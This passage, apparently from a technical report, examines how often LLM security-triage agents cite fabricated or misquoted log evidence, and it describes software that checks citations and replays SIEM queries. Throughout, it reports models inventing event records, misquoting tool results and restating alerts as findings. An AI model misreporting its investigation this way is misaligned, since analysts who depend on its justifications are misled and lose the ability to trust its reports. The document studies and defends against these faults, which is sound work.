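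Unsupported claims are unlikely to be independent, because a model that queries the wrong laptop may get several claims wrong at once. If each justification makes eight claims and 95% of all claims are supported, a justification has 0.4 unsupported claims on average. If no justification has more than one, 40% of justifications are faulty. If the unsupported claims all fall in justifications where every claim is unsupported, only 5% are faulty. The share of sound justifications could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 95%, and a study has to check whole justifications to measure it.

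The support rate also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose one justification makes 18 claims, all supported, and another makes two, both false. Pooling the claims gives a support rate of 90%, while averaging the two justifications' rates gives 50%.

A model can also score well on claim support by writing very little. A justification that only repeats the alert can score 100% without any investigation, so evaluators need a second measure that counts what the model left out.

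### DeepFaith

*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) provides the clearest published measurement of claim support in security reports. Its system writes short reports on multi-stage attacks, which is a later and larger task than triaging one alert. Two earlier systems by the same group process the logs first. One estimates which stage the attack has reached and picks a defensive action, and the other selects the events, times and reasons that best explain that choice. DeepFaith turns their output, rather than the raw logs, into labelled text fields, puts them in a prompt with an instruction to avoid unsupported claims, and has a language model write the report.

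The software then breaks the report into claims and compares them with the facts in the upstream output. The faithfulness score is

*F* = (number of claims that match a fact) / (number of claims in the report).

If *F* is below 0.8, the model writes the report again. The paper's worked example passes with 0.83, the score a six-claim report would get if one claim were unsupported. The paper does not explain how the software recognises a match or how many attempts it allows.

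The researchers simulated attacks on a test network with ordinary activity running in the background. They used LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, and compared DeepFaith with a fixed template and with two simpler ways of prompting the same model.

| Method | Faithfulness | Unsupported claims | "Hallucinated events" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.68 | 0.32 | 21.4% |
| Fixed template | 0.72 | 0.28 | 5.2% |
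| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 0.75 | 0.25 | 15.8% |
| DeepFaith without the rewriting loop | 0.86 | 0.14 | not reported |
| DeepFaith | 0.92 | 0.08 | 6.1% |

The rise in faithfulness from 0.68 to 0.92 and the fall in unsupported claims from 0.32 to 0.08 are the same result, although the paper presents them as two improvements. The reported rate of unsupported claims is always 1 minus the faithfulness score. The two would differ if the scoring allowed a model to abstain. In the experiment by Yun and colleagues, for instance, a reader could give a wrong answer by omitting a record without asserting anything unsupported.

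Most of the gain comes from giving the model organised evidence and clear instructions. The rewriting loop adds the last 0.06, and part of that is built into the design, because the loop rejects reports with low scores and the evaluation uses the same score. Removing the instructions about faithfulness lowered *F* to 0.79, a larger drop than removing the loop caused.

Many reports can contain an unsupported claim even when the average is 0.92. If every report made six claims and met the 0.8 threshold, none could contain more than one unsupported claim, and an average of 0.92 would mean that 48% of reports contained one.

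The template's score raises doubts about the measure. A template copies the upstream facts into fixed sentences, so nearly all its claims should match them, yet Phan and colleagues report that 28% do not. The matching software may miss facts that are worded differently, or the template may include stock phrases that count as claims. The paper also defines unsupported claims and hallucinated events in the same way, as claims that match no fact, but the template's rate of hallucinated events, shown in the last column, is only 5.2%. By that lower count, the template's rate is slightly below DeepFaith's, and its main weakness is omitting critical evidence, with an error rate of 22.5%.

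The larger limitation is that the reference facts come from models. In the paper's example, the upstream system gives a probability of 0.78 that the attacker is moving from one machine to another. If that estimate is wrong, a report that repeats it still counts as faithful. If the upstream system wrongly recorded Word as the parent of PowerShell on FIN-LT-07, a report naming Word could score 1.0 despite contradicting the raw logs, and a report correctly naming explorer.exe would score lower.

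The paper's measure of timing has a similar gap. It checks whether each time in the report appears somewhere in the list of important times, so a report that swaps the times of two events can pass unless the swap also breaks the chronological order. Temporal consistency rose from 0.60 with the plain prompt to 0.88 with DeepFaith.

### Explanations graded by another model

Most security benchmarks grade verdicts, and those that also examine explanations seldom check them against the logs. With ALERT-BENCH, for example, Tsegai and colleagues could count missed attacks and empty searches but not invented records.

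In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring how often cited evidence is unsupported. They gave five models logs from 51 scenarios, about half recorded on their own virtual machines and the rest taken from a public collection. The models had to decide whether activity was an attack, find three kinds of attacker behaviour (setting up lasting access, moving to other machines, and stealing data), and explain their answers.

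Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a one-paragraph description of the attack, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had compiled from the researchers' notes. Its instructions were to reward relevant details and penalise contradictions and irrelevant details. The explanations averaged 3.79 on the task of deciding whether an attack had occurred and between 4.23 and 4.64 on the other tasks.

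Those are good scores, but they cover only attacks that the models correctly identified. GPT-5 scored a perfect 5.00 for explaining movement between machines, although it found only 2 of 24 instances when it read the logs in their compact format. The benchmark does not score explanations of false alarms, which were common. On the public data, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 116 of 145 harmless stretches of log malicious. These unscored explanations are the most likely to contain false evidence, because they have to justify calling harmless activity an attack.

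The grader also checked explanations against the description of the attack, not the log records, so an invented process number could pass if nothing in the description contradicted it. As a check, two researchers rated 30 explanations by hand. They agreed moderately with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.409, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the grader agreed somewhat better with their consensus, at 0.575. Some of the researchers work at Google, whose models were among those tested, but the grader's scores showed no obvious bias in Google's favour. The two Gemini models received the lowest marks on two of the four tasks.

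In one part of the study, Anand and colleagues read the models' reasoning for 19 false alarms that at least four models had raised, and verified its consistency with the logs. In 18 cases the models relied heavily on suspicious-looking names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". The name was real, but the models read too much into it, so the evidence was overstated. This sample probably contained few fabrications, because four models can easily misread the same file name but are unlikely to invent the same one. Fabrications would be more likely among the 350 false alarms that only one or two models raised.

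### Benchmarks that ask for evidence

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) aims to distinguish real investigation from "alert parroting", the researchers' term for restating the alert as if it were a finding. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services and tested the company's own agent. They built 794 cases from 129 past incidents, replaying the attacks in cloud accounts so that the logs would be authentic. The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms.

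For each case, security engineers listed the findings that a thorough investigation should produce. The paper reports that the agent produced an average of 5.67 findings that went beyond the alert and covered 41.9% of the expected ones. That overall coverage figure can't be right, because it equals the result for the best of the four attack categories, and the other three are between 18.0% and 35.7%. Weighting the categories by their number of attacks gives about 34%. The same table reports that 68.4% of cases had at least five such findings but only 64.6% had at least three, which is impossible.

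Even a corrected figure would not measure false evidence, because it measures recall, the share of expected findings that appear in the report. An invented finding does not lower it. The matching is also loose. The software accepts an expected finding if its wording overlaps enough with a sentence in the agent's report, measured by the longest sequence of words that the two share in order. The threshold is 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if the expected finding is "explorer.exe started encoded PowerShell on FIN-LT-07 at 09:14" and the agent writes "Word started encoded PowerShell on FIN-LT-07 at 09:14", seven of the eight words match. The score is 0.875, so the agent gets credit for the finding even though it named the wrong parent process.

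Begimher and colleagues also use a model as a sceptical judge. Its default verdict is that no attack took place, and it changes that verdict only if the investigation supplies concrete forensic evidence beyond the alert. This should catch vague justifications but may do little against fabricated ones, because an invented record with an exact time and event number looks concrete, and the paper does not describe the judge looking up records. The paper also does not report how many investigations the judge rejected. On another measure, the agent used every expected tool in every category, which makes wholly invented investigations unlikely but does not show that the agent reported the results correctly.

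*Benchmarking the Agentic SOC*, Elastic's comparison of models, checks more directly for lookups that never happened. It describes running each model in Elastic's own agent against one synthetic intrusion, with 21 prompts, three for each of seven skills. The software saves every tool call with its inputs and results. A grader, either a person or a model, sees these records without the model's name and gives a single mark from 1 to 10 for the quality of the answer and the choice of tools. An answer that skips a required tool call can't score above 6, however plausible it is.

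The synthetic malware has the hash of a standard harmless test file that antivirus engines flag by design, so the grader knows what VirusTotal should return. It is easy to catch a model that gives a detection count without sending the hash. If the model sends the hash, receives 4 and writes 41, as in claim (d), the grader can catch the misquote by comparing its count with the saved records.

In Elastic's table of results from November 2026, 55 models score between 3 and 9 for analysing alerts. Claude Opus 5 scores 9, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 7 and GPT-6 Astra scores 4, although GPT-6 Astra scores 9 for threat hunting. Each score is based on three prompts. A 4 could result from a wrong verdict, a missing tool call, an invented result or some mixture, and Elastic lists fabricated verdicts among the failures it sees but doesn't give a count. Elastic is testing its own product with a scenario it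 designed, but most of the models belong to other companies, so it has less reason to favour one than their developers would.

### Citations that always resolve

Some benchmarks record the exact log entries that an agent cites, but their software removes fabricated citations before anyone can count them. In *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), agents reconstruct the order of an attack from numbered pieces of evidence. Before scoring, the software deletes any citation to evidence the agent never retrieved, along with any step left without a citation. This filtering is sensible for a working tool. The best model completed only 39.6% of the 849 steps without an earlier failure.

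*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepts only citations to records that the agent's searches returned, so every citation in a valid report points to a real record. It then tests whether the cited records are sufficient. For each attack action, such as a program creating a file, it defines which combinations of records would prove that the action happened. One record is often not enough. For example, a file-creation record may identify the program only by a process number, so a second record is needed to link that number to a name.

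Eleven models investigated synthetic logs from ten attacks under varying conditions. On average, their searches returned sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the available logs could prove, but their reports cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%. The gap was widest for actions that could be proved only by combining records. The models cited the necessary record for 42.8% of actions when one was enough, but cited both records for only 11.6% when a specific pair was needed.

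The 25.0% also counts actions that a report never mentioned, so it does not mean that 75% of the reports' claims were unsupported. A missing citation is also a less serious fault than a false one. Wang and colleagues read 56 reports, all by agents running the model MiniMax-M3, and checked what each claimed about one chosen attack action. In half of the cases, they had deleted the records that would prove the action. Only 17 reports mentioned it. Of these, 5 added a specific detail that the cited records did not support, 4 had no such fault, and 8 remained unresolved. In one example, a report described network connections at ten-minute intervals, but its citations led to two real records of connections almost 75 minutes apart.

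### No rate for deployed triage

There appears to be no published fabrication rate for a deployed triage system. Google Cloud reports more than five million investigations but gives no such rate. At the internet company that Li and colleagues studied, human reviewers checked attack entry points rather than citations.

It would be tempting to fill the gap by averaging the published results, but they measure different things.

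| Study | What it counts | What it compares with | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Claims in a report | Output of upstream models | Matching software |
| Anand and colleagues | Explanations of correctly detected attacks | A description of the attack | A language model |
| Begimher and colleagues | Findings that engineers expected | The engineers' list | Word overlap |
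| Elastic | Answers to set tasks | An answer key and the saved tool calls | A person or a model |
| Wang and colleagues | Attack actions that the logs can prove | Sets of sufficient records | Fixed rules |

Leaving an attack action out of a report lowers the score used by Wang and colleagues but not DeepFaith's. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) instead counts the malicious events that a model flags in raw Windows logs and does not grade explanations. The best of the five models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of these events.

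Even within one study, the rate can differ several-fold depending on the denominator. Of the 56 reports that Wang and colleagues read, five had an unsupported detail. Those five are 9% of all 56 reports, 29% of the 17 that mentioned the action, and 56% of the 9 for which the reviewers could determine whether the detail was supported.

Using a model as the grader especially distorts low rates. Suppose a grader catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. If 2% of claims are unsupported, it will flag 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.5%, and three quarters of those flags will be mistakes. If 10% are unsupported, it will flag 12.5%. If two agents had these rates, the fivefold difference between them would appear less than twofold. Correcting for this requires knowing the grader's error rates on the same kind of text, which few studies report. *LLMs in the SOC (Part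 1)*, from SentinelLABS, a security vendor's research group, reviewed four other security benchmarks and found that all of them used a language model to write questions or grade answers, often one from the same company as the models being tested.

The logs also differ from those of a working SOC. Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing the separate network logs and leaving only those recorded on the machines themselves. Among actions that could be proved with or without the network logs, the share with sufficient citations fell only slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But 35.5% of the actions that had sufficient citations before the change no longer had them afterwards, while other actions gained them. Some of this turnover may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, a stable average doesn't guarantee that an agent will document the same parts of an attack when an organisation's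 logging changes.

A SOC could measure its own rate of unsupported evidence by drawing a random sample of justifications, including those for dismissed alerts, and having people open every cited record soon after the model wrote the text. It would also need a baseline, because human analysts mistype event numbers too. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses a baseline for scholarly references. It measures how far the share of references that match no known publication has risen above its level before language models came into use, rather than treating every unmatched reference as an AI invention.

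The sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers checked 300 justifications and found no fabricated records, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Over five million investigations, a 1% rate would mean up to 50,000 case files with a fabricated record.

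## Checking cited records and queries against the SIEM

Ordinary software can do much of the work of verifying a justification, such as looking up event numbers and comparing process names, without an analyst or a second language model. It can run before anyone reads the justification, but it needs access to the SIEM, a link from each citation to its record, and a saved copy of what the model's tools returned. The software cannot judge whether the records justify calling the activity an attack.

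### How a record check works

The software takes one justification at a time and works through five steps.

1. Split the justification into claims, each with its citation and the values it asserts.
2. Resolve each citation to one record.
3. Convert the claimed values and the record's values to a common form, then compare them field by field.
4. Confirm any parent-child link between processes by their unique identifiers.
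5. Mark each claim as pass, fail or cannot check, and give the reason.

Suppose a claim cites record *r* and asserts the value *v*ᵢ for the field *f*ᵢ. Let *N*ᵢ be the conversion rule for that field. The claim passes if and only if *N*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ) = *N*ᵢ(*r*[*f*ᵢ]) for every *i*.

Splitting prose into claims usually takes a language model, which can drop or change a claim. It is safer to have the triage model write its claims as structured data, for example event 4471, field "parent", value "winword.exe". The analyst must read the same claims that the software checked, because if the model also writes separate prose, the structured claim can name explorer.exe while the prose names Word.

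The software needs the machine, log and event number to find a cited record, because event numbers can repeat. It should look for the record in both the saved results of the model's searches (including the original alert) and the SIEM.

| In the saved results | In the SIEM now | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare the claim with the record |
| Yes | No | Compare the claim with the saved copy, and find out why the record has gone |
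| No | Yes | The record is real, but the model never retrieved it |
| No | No | The citation is fabricated, if the saved results are complete |

A claim can be supported even if the model never retrieved the record it cites. The software should still flag the citation, because the model may have guessed a record number that happens to exist.

The conversion rules differ by field, and the software should publish them with its results. It should convert times to UTC before comparing them. Windows normally ignores letter case in file names, so POWERSHELL.EXE and powershell.exe match. Changing the case of a letter in Base64 text changes what the text decodes to, so a rule that lowercased everything could pass an altered command. Many log formats double each backslash, so `C:\\Windows\\explorer.exe` in the stored record is the same path as `C:\Windows\explorer.exe` in the justification.

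After these conversions, the match should be exact. Some text-matching tools accept similar strings, which is dangerous with process names. For example, iexplore.exe (Internet Explorer) and explorer.exe (the Windows desktop) are both twelve characters long and differ by two edits, so a tool that accepts 80% similarity would treat them as the same program. The match must also be in the right field, since a login record can name two different users.

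Links between processes need particular care because Windows reuses process numbers. Suppose the justification also claims that the PowerShell process on FIN-LT-07 started a program called sync.exe. PowerShell ran as process 6120 and exited at 09:15. At 09:32 Windows gave the number 6120 to a backup tool, which started sync.exe at 09:40. The record for sync.exe lists its parent as process 6120, so software that matches on the number alone could link it to PowerShell and pass a false claim. Matching on Sysmon's unique identifiers links sync.exe to the backup tool instead. If a log source has no such identifiers, the software can match on the machine, the process number and the period when each process was running. Without a record of when the first process exited, the link may be impossible to confirm.

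The same mistake can occur before the model writes anything. Google Cloud's agent builds a process tree during its investigation. If a tree like this contained a bad link, a model could quote the tree accurately and still name the wrong parent process. A checker should therefore compare the named parent with the process-start records rather than the tree.

The software has to keep "cannot check" separate from pass and fail. If it counts unresolved claims as failures, analysts will soon learn to ignore its warnings, and if it counts them as passes, a justification with no citations at all will pass.

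### Claims (a) to (c) on FIN-LT-07

Claim (a) is that encoded PowerShell ran at 09:14. The software finds event 4471 in the saved results and in the SIEM. The times agree after conversion to UTC, and the program field ends in powershell.exe. To test the word "encoded", the software needs a rule, such as requiring the command line to contain PowerShell's -EncodedCommand option or an accepted abbreviation like -enc. The command line meets this rule, so the claim passes.

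Claim (b) is that Word started the process. The software translates "Word" into winword.exe, the name of Word's program file, and compares that with the parent field. The field contains explorer.exe, so the claim fails. The software can show the analyst the correct value beside the false one.

Claim (c) cites event 4490 as evidence of a connection to 203.0.113.40. The SIEM holds no such event, but this alone doesn't prove that the model invented it. Windows numbers the records in each log consecutively, so if the SIEM holds 4489 and 4491, the laptop may have written a 4490 that never reached the SIEM. However, the saved tool results don't contain event 4490 either, so the model can't have read it. The software therefore marks the citation as fabricated, but leaves open whether the laptop made the connection.

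That conclusion depends on the saved results being complete. Dai and colleagues found that some agent software leaves tool calls out of its records. When that happens, the checking software should mark claim (c) as "cannot check".

Returning a failed claim to the model for correction works well for claim (b), where the record contains the right answer. For claim (c), however, the model might try other event numbers until one resolves. The software should limit the number of attempts and keep the failed versions, so that a reviewer can see how many attempts came before the final citation.

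### Replaying a query

No single record can confirm a count such as "286 failed logins" or claim (e), that no other host contacted the address. The software can check these claims by query replay, which means rerunning the query attached to the claim and comparing the result with the claim. It should take the query from the log of executed tool calls, because a model asked to restate its query may write a better one than it ran.

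Before replaying the query, the software must validate its syntax and check every field name against a list of fields specific to the source. Otherwise, claim (e) could pass because of an invented field. For example, if the model used "destination_address" when the logs use "dest_ip", and the SIEM returns no rows for unknown fields, both the original search and the replay would find nothing.

The replay must not change any data. Eilertsen and colleagues enforce suitable limits in code on the queries their model writes. Each query must be a single SELECT statement, which only reads data, and must use one named table. Their software rejects unsafe keywords, inserts the start and end times itself, and caps the number of rows. It records separately whether each query ran without an error and whether it returned anything.

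A fixed time range matters because many queries use relative times. A sample query in Elastic's *Triage Attack Discovery findings* selects findings from the past day by subtracting one day from the current time. It covers a different period on Tuesday than it did on Monday, so replay software should replace the current time with the time of the original run.

The checker then compares the replayed results with those the model reported. Suppose the model searched at 09:20 and reported 286 failed logins, but a replay at 11:00 over the same period finds 291. Many SIEMs store the time each record arrived as well as the time of the event. If 286 of the records had arrived by 09:20, the model reported its search correctly and five records came in late. If all 291 had arrived by then, either the original result was incomplete or the model misreported it. The saved result will show which.

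A replayed query can also return incomplete results without failing. Elasticsearch divides an index into parts called shards, and a search may return results from some shards while others time out. Elastic's release notes describe a fix that makes one of its investigation screens warn users when this happens. Replay software should read the same status information and mark the claim as "cannot check" if the results are incomplete.

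### Honest claims that fail

Records that arrive late can make an accurate claim look wrong by raising the count, as in the example of the failed logins. Expired retention lowers the count instead. If the SIEM deletes old records every night, a replay three months later may find only 40 of the 286 logins, or none.

Permissions can also change the result. Some SIEMs hide records that an account is not allowed to read and return the rest without an error, so a checker with less access than the agent will see fewer matches. In its documentation for the Security Alert Triage Agent, Microsoft tells customers to give the people who oversee the agent at least the same permissions as the agent. An account that replays queries also needs at least the agent's permissions. If the agent's access has changed since the investigation, the software should report that with the result.

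The SIEM's display can hide a real record. Elastic's *Manage discoveries from the Attacks view* explains that an attack may appear with 0 alerts if it falls within the selected time range but its alerts do not. A separate tab still lists all of the alerts by default, but an analyst who looked only at the filtered table could conclude that the model had invented them.

Sometimes a cited identifier is missing from the logs because the alerting software, rather than the language model, created it. In *The original document/raw event can't be found*, a post on Elastic's forum, a user describes an alert from a threshold rule, which fires when the number of matching events passes a limit. The alert includes a source event's identifier, but the user cannot find that event in the logs. The identifier has the format of one computed from other text, which suggests that the rule's software generated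 it to represent the whole group of events. If a language model copied this identifier into a justification, it would be quoting the alert correctly, but a checker that searched only the raw logs would label the citation fabricated. The checker must therefore be able to recognize which alert types carry such identifiers.

### Uninformative claims that pass

Replaying a query can confirm the reported result even if the query is useless as evidence. Suppose a justification cites 5,210 network records from FIN-LT-07 as matching the behaviour of a known backdoor. The query selects connections whose destination port is 0 or higher, which is every connection the laptop made. The replay returns 5,210 records, so the claim passes the check.

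The software can catch this by rerunning the query without the condition, over the same source and period. If both queries return the same number of records, the condition excluded nothing, and the original count shows only how much traffic the laptop produced.

Query conditions that match many records, but not all, are harder to judge. In a sample plan from Eilertsen and colleagues, the model searches alert messages for any of about ten strings, including "password", "upload" and "php". A non-empty result shows only that at least one message contained one of these strings, so it does not support a claim that someone uploaded a malicious file. The citation should lead to the matching messages, because the query and the count are too vague to check the claim.

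A claim can also match the SIEM record by luck. Elastic's *Run Attack Discovery from a workflow* describes a setting that controls which alert fields go to the language model. If an organisation withholds the user name and the model writes "administrator" anyway, the claim may still match the record. Comparing the claim with the fields the model received would show that the user name was not among them.

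### Replay and saved results compared

Saving the original query result is better than replaying the query for detecting misquotes, because it avoids most of the false alarms that replaying produces. Late-arriving records, expired retention periods and changed permissions don't alter a saved copy, so the software can compare the model's text with what the model received.

Checking a claim against saved search results won't catch a bad search. If the model used the wrong field name, the saved result is empty, which matches the claim that nothing was found. Replaying the query against the SIEM can find the missed records, but only if the software first corrects or widens the query.

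Storage space is seldom a good reason to choose only one. The pipeline of Eilertsen and colleagues runs four prepared queries and one written by the model, each limited to five rows, so a round of searching returns at most 25 database rows. At 1 kilobyte a row, five million rounds would take up 125 gigabytes. Query results with thousands of records take more space, and for those the software can save the query, the count and the record identifiers instead. Privacy may be a greater obstacle, because a saved copy can remain after the date an organisation has set for deleting its logs.

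### Letting software write the evidence

A system can also prevent some faults by limiting what the model writes. Instead of typing a process name, the model chooses a record and a field, such as event 4471 and "parent", and the software inserts the stored value. If the model chooses an event with no stored record, such as 4490, the software rejects the citation before the sentence is written.

The model can still choose the wrong record or draw a bad conclusion from the right one. For example, it might write that a document macro launched the attack because of the program that started PowerShell, and leave the software to fill in that program's name from the record. If the record lists explorer.exe, the finished sentence would say that a macro launched the attack because explorer.exe started PowerShell. An analyst has a fair chance of noticing that contradiction, whereas a justification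 that named Word would look consistent. This protection is lost if the model can also type process names in the surrounding text, so the software has to search that text for names, addresses, hashes and numbers it did not insert.

This method works best for short values. For a long encoded command, the software could insert the full text in an expandable field. For a count, it could insert the number with the source and period searched. Claim (e) would then read "no other host in the network logs from 09:10 to 09:20", and a reader would immediately see the limits of the search.

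### Exact quotation in Holmes

Another approach requires the model to quote its evidence word for word. *Holmes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a server with traffic. Software extracts readable text and statistics from captured network packets and puts them in an "Evidence Pack". The paper's Quote Rule requires each item of key evidence in the model's report to include at least one exact string from the pack, in backticks.

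The paper attributes enforcement of this rule to "prompt engineering", meaning the instructions tell the model to comply. The code it describes checks only that the reply is valid JSON, a structured text format, with the required fields and types. If the check fails, the code sends the errors back to the model for correction. A program could also search the Evidence Pack for each quotation, but the paper describes no such step, so an invented quotation in a well-formed reply would pass the check.

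The search would be easy to add, but the rule would still be weak because it requires only one exact string per item. The claim "Word started `powershell.exe`" would pass if `powershell.exe` appeared anywhere in the pack. A stronger rule would require a quotation for every value the claim depends on, including the parent process's name.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues state that the rule significantly reduces hallucinations, but they report no count of false quotations and no test without the rule. Their results concern whether the agent, which used the small model OpenPangu-7B, correctly named the type of attack. It did so in six of the ten incidents they list from a 15-minute replay of recorded and scripted attacks.

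The agent misclassified one attack even though its evidence was accurate. The Evidence Pack showed that about 97.7% of packets carried only an ACK flag, which marks an acknowledgement, and the attack was an ACK flood. The agent called it a SYN flood, which uses requests to open a connection, with a confidence of 0.95. Across the ten incidents, its average confidence was 0.92 when it was wrong and 0.87 when it was right. A reviewer who has time to open the saved Evidence Pack can easily find such errors afterwards.

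### Predefined queries and uncertain verdicts

Engineers can prevent some faults by writing and testing the queries in advance, so that the model can't invent a field name in them or leave out the time limit. The menu described earlier, which Eilertsen and colleagues gave their model, consists of such queries on alerts from Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic.

Software can also easily check whether a model chose a query from a fixed list. The paper's sample plan includes a query called "timeline_alerts", which is missing from the paper's printed list of options. The list may be incomplete, or the model may have made up the name. A program that accepts only registered names would reject an invented one without running anything.

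The researchers tested four models on two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server, one recorded during an attack and one outside it. Each model investigated each set 100 times, starting from an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour".

| Model | Attack logs called malicious | Harmless logs called harmless | Harmless logs called uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 89% | 10% |
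| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 85% | 14% |

Accuracy on the attack logs averaged 93%. Of the 400 runs on harmless logs, only 2 ended in a malicious verdict, but 43% ended in an uncertain one. GPT-5-mini, which recognised the attack best, asked for a second round of searches in 98 of its 100 harmless runs and remained uncertain every time. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* points out that the model would send every false alarm to a human reviewer. Since most alerts are harmless, a SOC using it this way would save little work.

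The menu may be partly responsible, because its prepared queries all rank or filter alerts, which helps to reveal an attack but does little to explain ordinary activity. It can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3 usually reached a harmless verdict with the same menu. Eilertsen and colleagues argue that avoiding wrong verdicts matters more than avoiding uncertain ones, and that analysts still save time if the system settles only some alerts.

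For comparison, the researchers gave the same models only the alert and a summary of the logs, and none of them identified the attack in any run. This shows that searching the logs helps, but not that prepared queries work better than ones the model writes, since no version of the system relied on the model's own queries alone. With 100 runs on each of two sets of logs, the percentages also measure how consistently a model handles two situations, and results for other attacks could be very different.

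Even with prepared queries, the write-up can misreport the results. The paper describes code that checks the queries, but the model that summarises the results has only a written instruction never to invent data, so it could receive a correct count of 286 and write 268.

### Citations to whole files

Some systems cite a source that is real but too large or too condensed to check. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs prepared queries, condenses the matching records into summaries, and by default gives the model the seven summaries most relevant to each question. Each summary includes the name of its source file, and the model attributes its findings to these files. With Claude Sonnet 4, the system found an average of 94% of the expected answers in 17 malware cases.

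One of these cases contains 3,694 log events. A login summary lists 11 records for the user shutchenson from the address 10.1.17.215. Another lists four downloads of a PowerShell script from an outside server to the same address. The system concludes that shutchenson downloaded the script. A reader who follows the two file citations can confirm the name, the address and the counts. The printed summaries don't include times, so the reader would need the 15 underlying records to tell whether shutchenson was logged in during the downloads.

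The same case shows how a wrong answer could pass. The GPT models confused the computer's name, DESKTOP-L8C5GSJ, with the user's name. The login summary lists both names in the same format. A citation to that file would resolve for either answer, and a text search would find either name. Only checking what kind of account each record describes would expose the mistake.

Cadet and colleagues also found that when an answer listed several items, Claude Sonnet 4 cited more than one summary 95% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 33% of the time. The models themselves reported which summaries they used, so these figures show how the models cite, not whether the citations are right. Storing the identifiers of the underlying records with each summary would let software check both.

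The designs would have had different effects on the false claims about FIN-LT-07.

| Design | (b) Wrong parent process | (c) Nonexistent event | (e) Ten-minute search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software inserts the values | Prevents it, if the model cannot type process names | Prevents it | Shows the limit, if it also inserts the source and period |
| Exact quotation, enforced by code | Catches it only if the parent's name needs a quotation | Catches it, if the event number needs a quotation | No effect |
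| Predefined queries | No effect | No effect | Helps if the query covers a longer period |
| File-level citations | No effect | No effect | No effect |

### What deployed products check

Elastic's Attack Discovery, which groups related alerts into possible attacks and has a language model describe each one, has the clearest documented check. According to Elastic's *Configure Attack Discovery settings from the Attacks view*, the default validation removes any discovery that cites an alert identifier outside the set of alerts analysed. Elastic calls these "hallucinated IDs". The check covers identifiers that do not exist and those of real alerts that were not in the analysis. Rejecting the latter is sensible because the model had no access to those alerts.

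If the model correctly links nine alerts but adds one invented identifier, removing the whole discovery means analysts lose the description of a real attack, although the nine alerts remain in the SIEM. The run details show timings and counts for the retrieval, generation and validation stages, so an administrator can look for discoveries that disappeared. The documentation does not give the share of discoveries that the check removes.

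The documented check covers identifiers, not the description. A discovery could cite the correct alert, wrongly name Word as the parent process, and still pass. Elastic leaves it to analysts to compare the description with the alerts. In its triage guide, it tells them to treat each discovery as a hypothesis and ask whether the narrative makes sense given the alerts. Elastic also supplies a query that retrieves alerts by their identifiers. An analyst who uses it should count the rows, because a search for four identifiers will return three alerts and no error if the fourth does not exist.

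Customers can replace the default validation with their own workflow. Elastic provides an example that runs the standard checks, then changes the discovery before saving it. A customer could add the field comparison there, so that software checks the parent process before an analyst sees the text. A workflow written from scratch should still check the identifiers.

Attack Discovery looks for attacks across many alerts. Elastic's tool for triaging individual alerts has weaker documented safeguards. Elastic's *Alert analysis workflow* page describes how the tool collects related alerts and the history of similar ones, sends them to a model, and writes the verdict, confidence and rationale in the alert's notes. The page mentions no step that compares the rationale with the logs.

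This matters because the workflow can close alerts by itself. According to the documentation, it does so by default when the model classifies an alert as a false positive with a confidence of at least 0.85. Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, a promotional blog post, says automatic closing is off until a customer enables it. The workflow runs automatically only for detection rules a customer attaches to it, but a customer who relied on the blog post could attach a rule without realising that alerts might close. The setting is worth checking in the product.

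Besides opening the timeline, an analyst can have Google Cloud's agent run the investigation again. Unlike a query replay, a second run may use different searches, because the agent plans part of its investigation as it goes. The two runs can therefore disagree even if both quoted their evidence correctly. Google also asks users to focus their feedback on the severity verdict, so a correct verdict with a false citation may well get a thumbs up. Microsoft's agent shows the evidence behind its verdict, a diagram of its decision process and a list of its steps. Neither company's account of how its agent works mentions comparing the written explanation with the stored records.

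Vendors sound more confident in their marketing. Elastic promises "grounded attack narratives". Google says in its announcement that its agent "references its sources". Microsoft (2026) says that each finding from a related product, the Security Analyst Agent, includes "clear reasoning and supporting evidence". All three descriptions could fit a justification that cites event 4490, because none specifies a test that the citation would have to pass.

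Products may run checks that their documentation leaves out. A buyer can ask what the software does when a justification cites a record that the software's tools never returned, and what it does when the record exists but contains a different value from the one cited. Attack Discovery's documentation covers the first case, but only for alerts. A customer can test the second case on its own logs by comparing the process names, users and addresses in a sample of justifications with the fields of the cited records.

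## Checking whether a record supports the conclusion

Exact matching doesn't check whether a correctly quoted record supports the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose a justification reads: "An attacker took over j.meyer's account, which signed in from Lisbon at 14:05, 40 minutes after a sign-in from Hamburg." The SIEM contains both sign-in records, and the name, times and cities match. The claim about an attacker could still be wrong, because neither record shows who signed in.

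### What a successful login shows

Windows records a successful login as event 4624. According to Microsoft's *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on*, the computer being accessed writes this event when it creates a session. The event shows that the computer accepted the login, which also happens when an attacker uses a stolen password.

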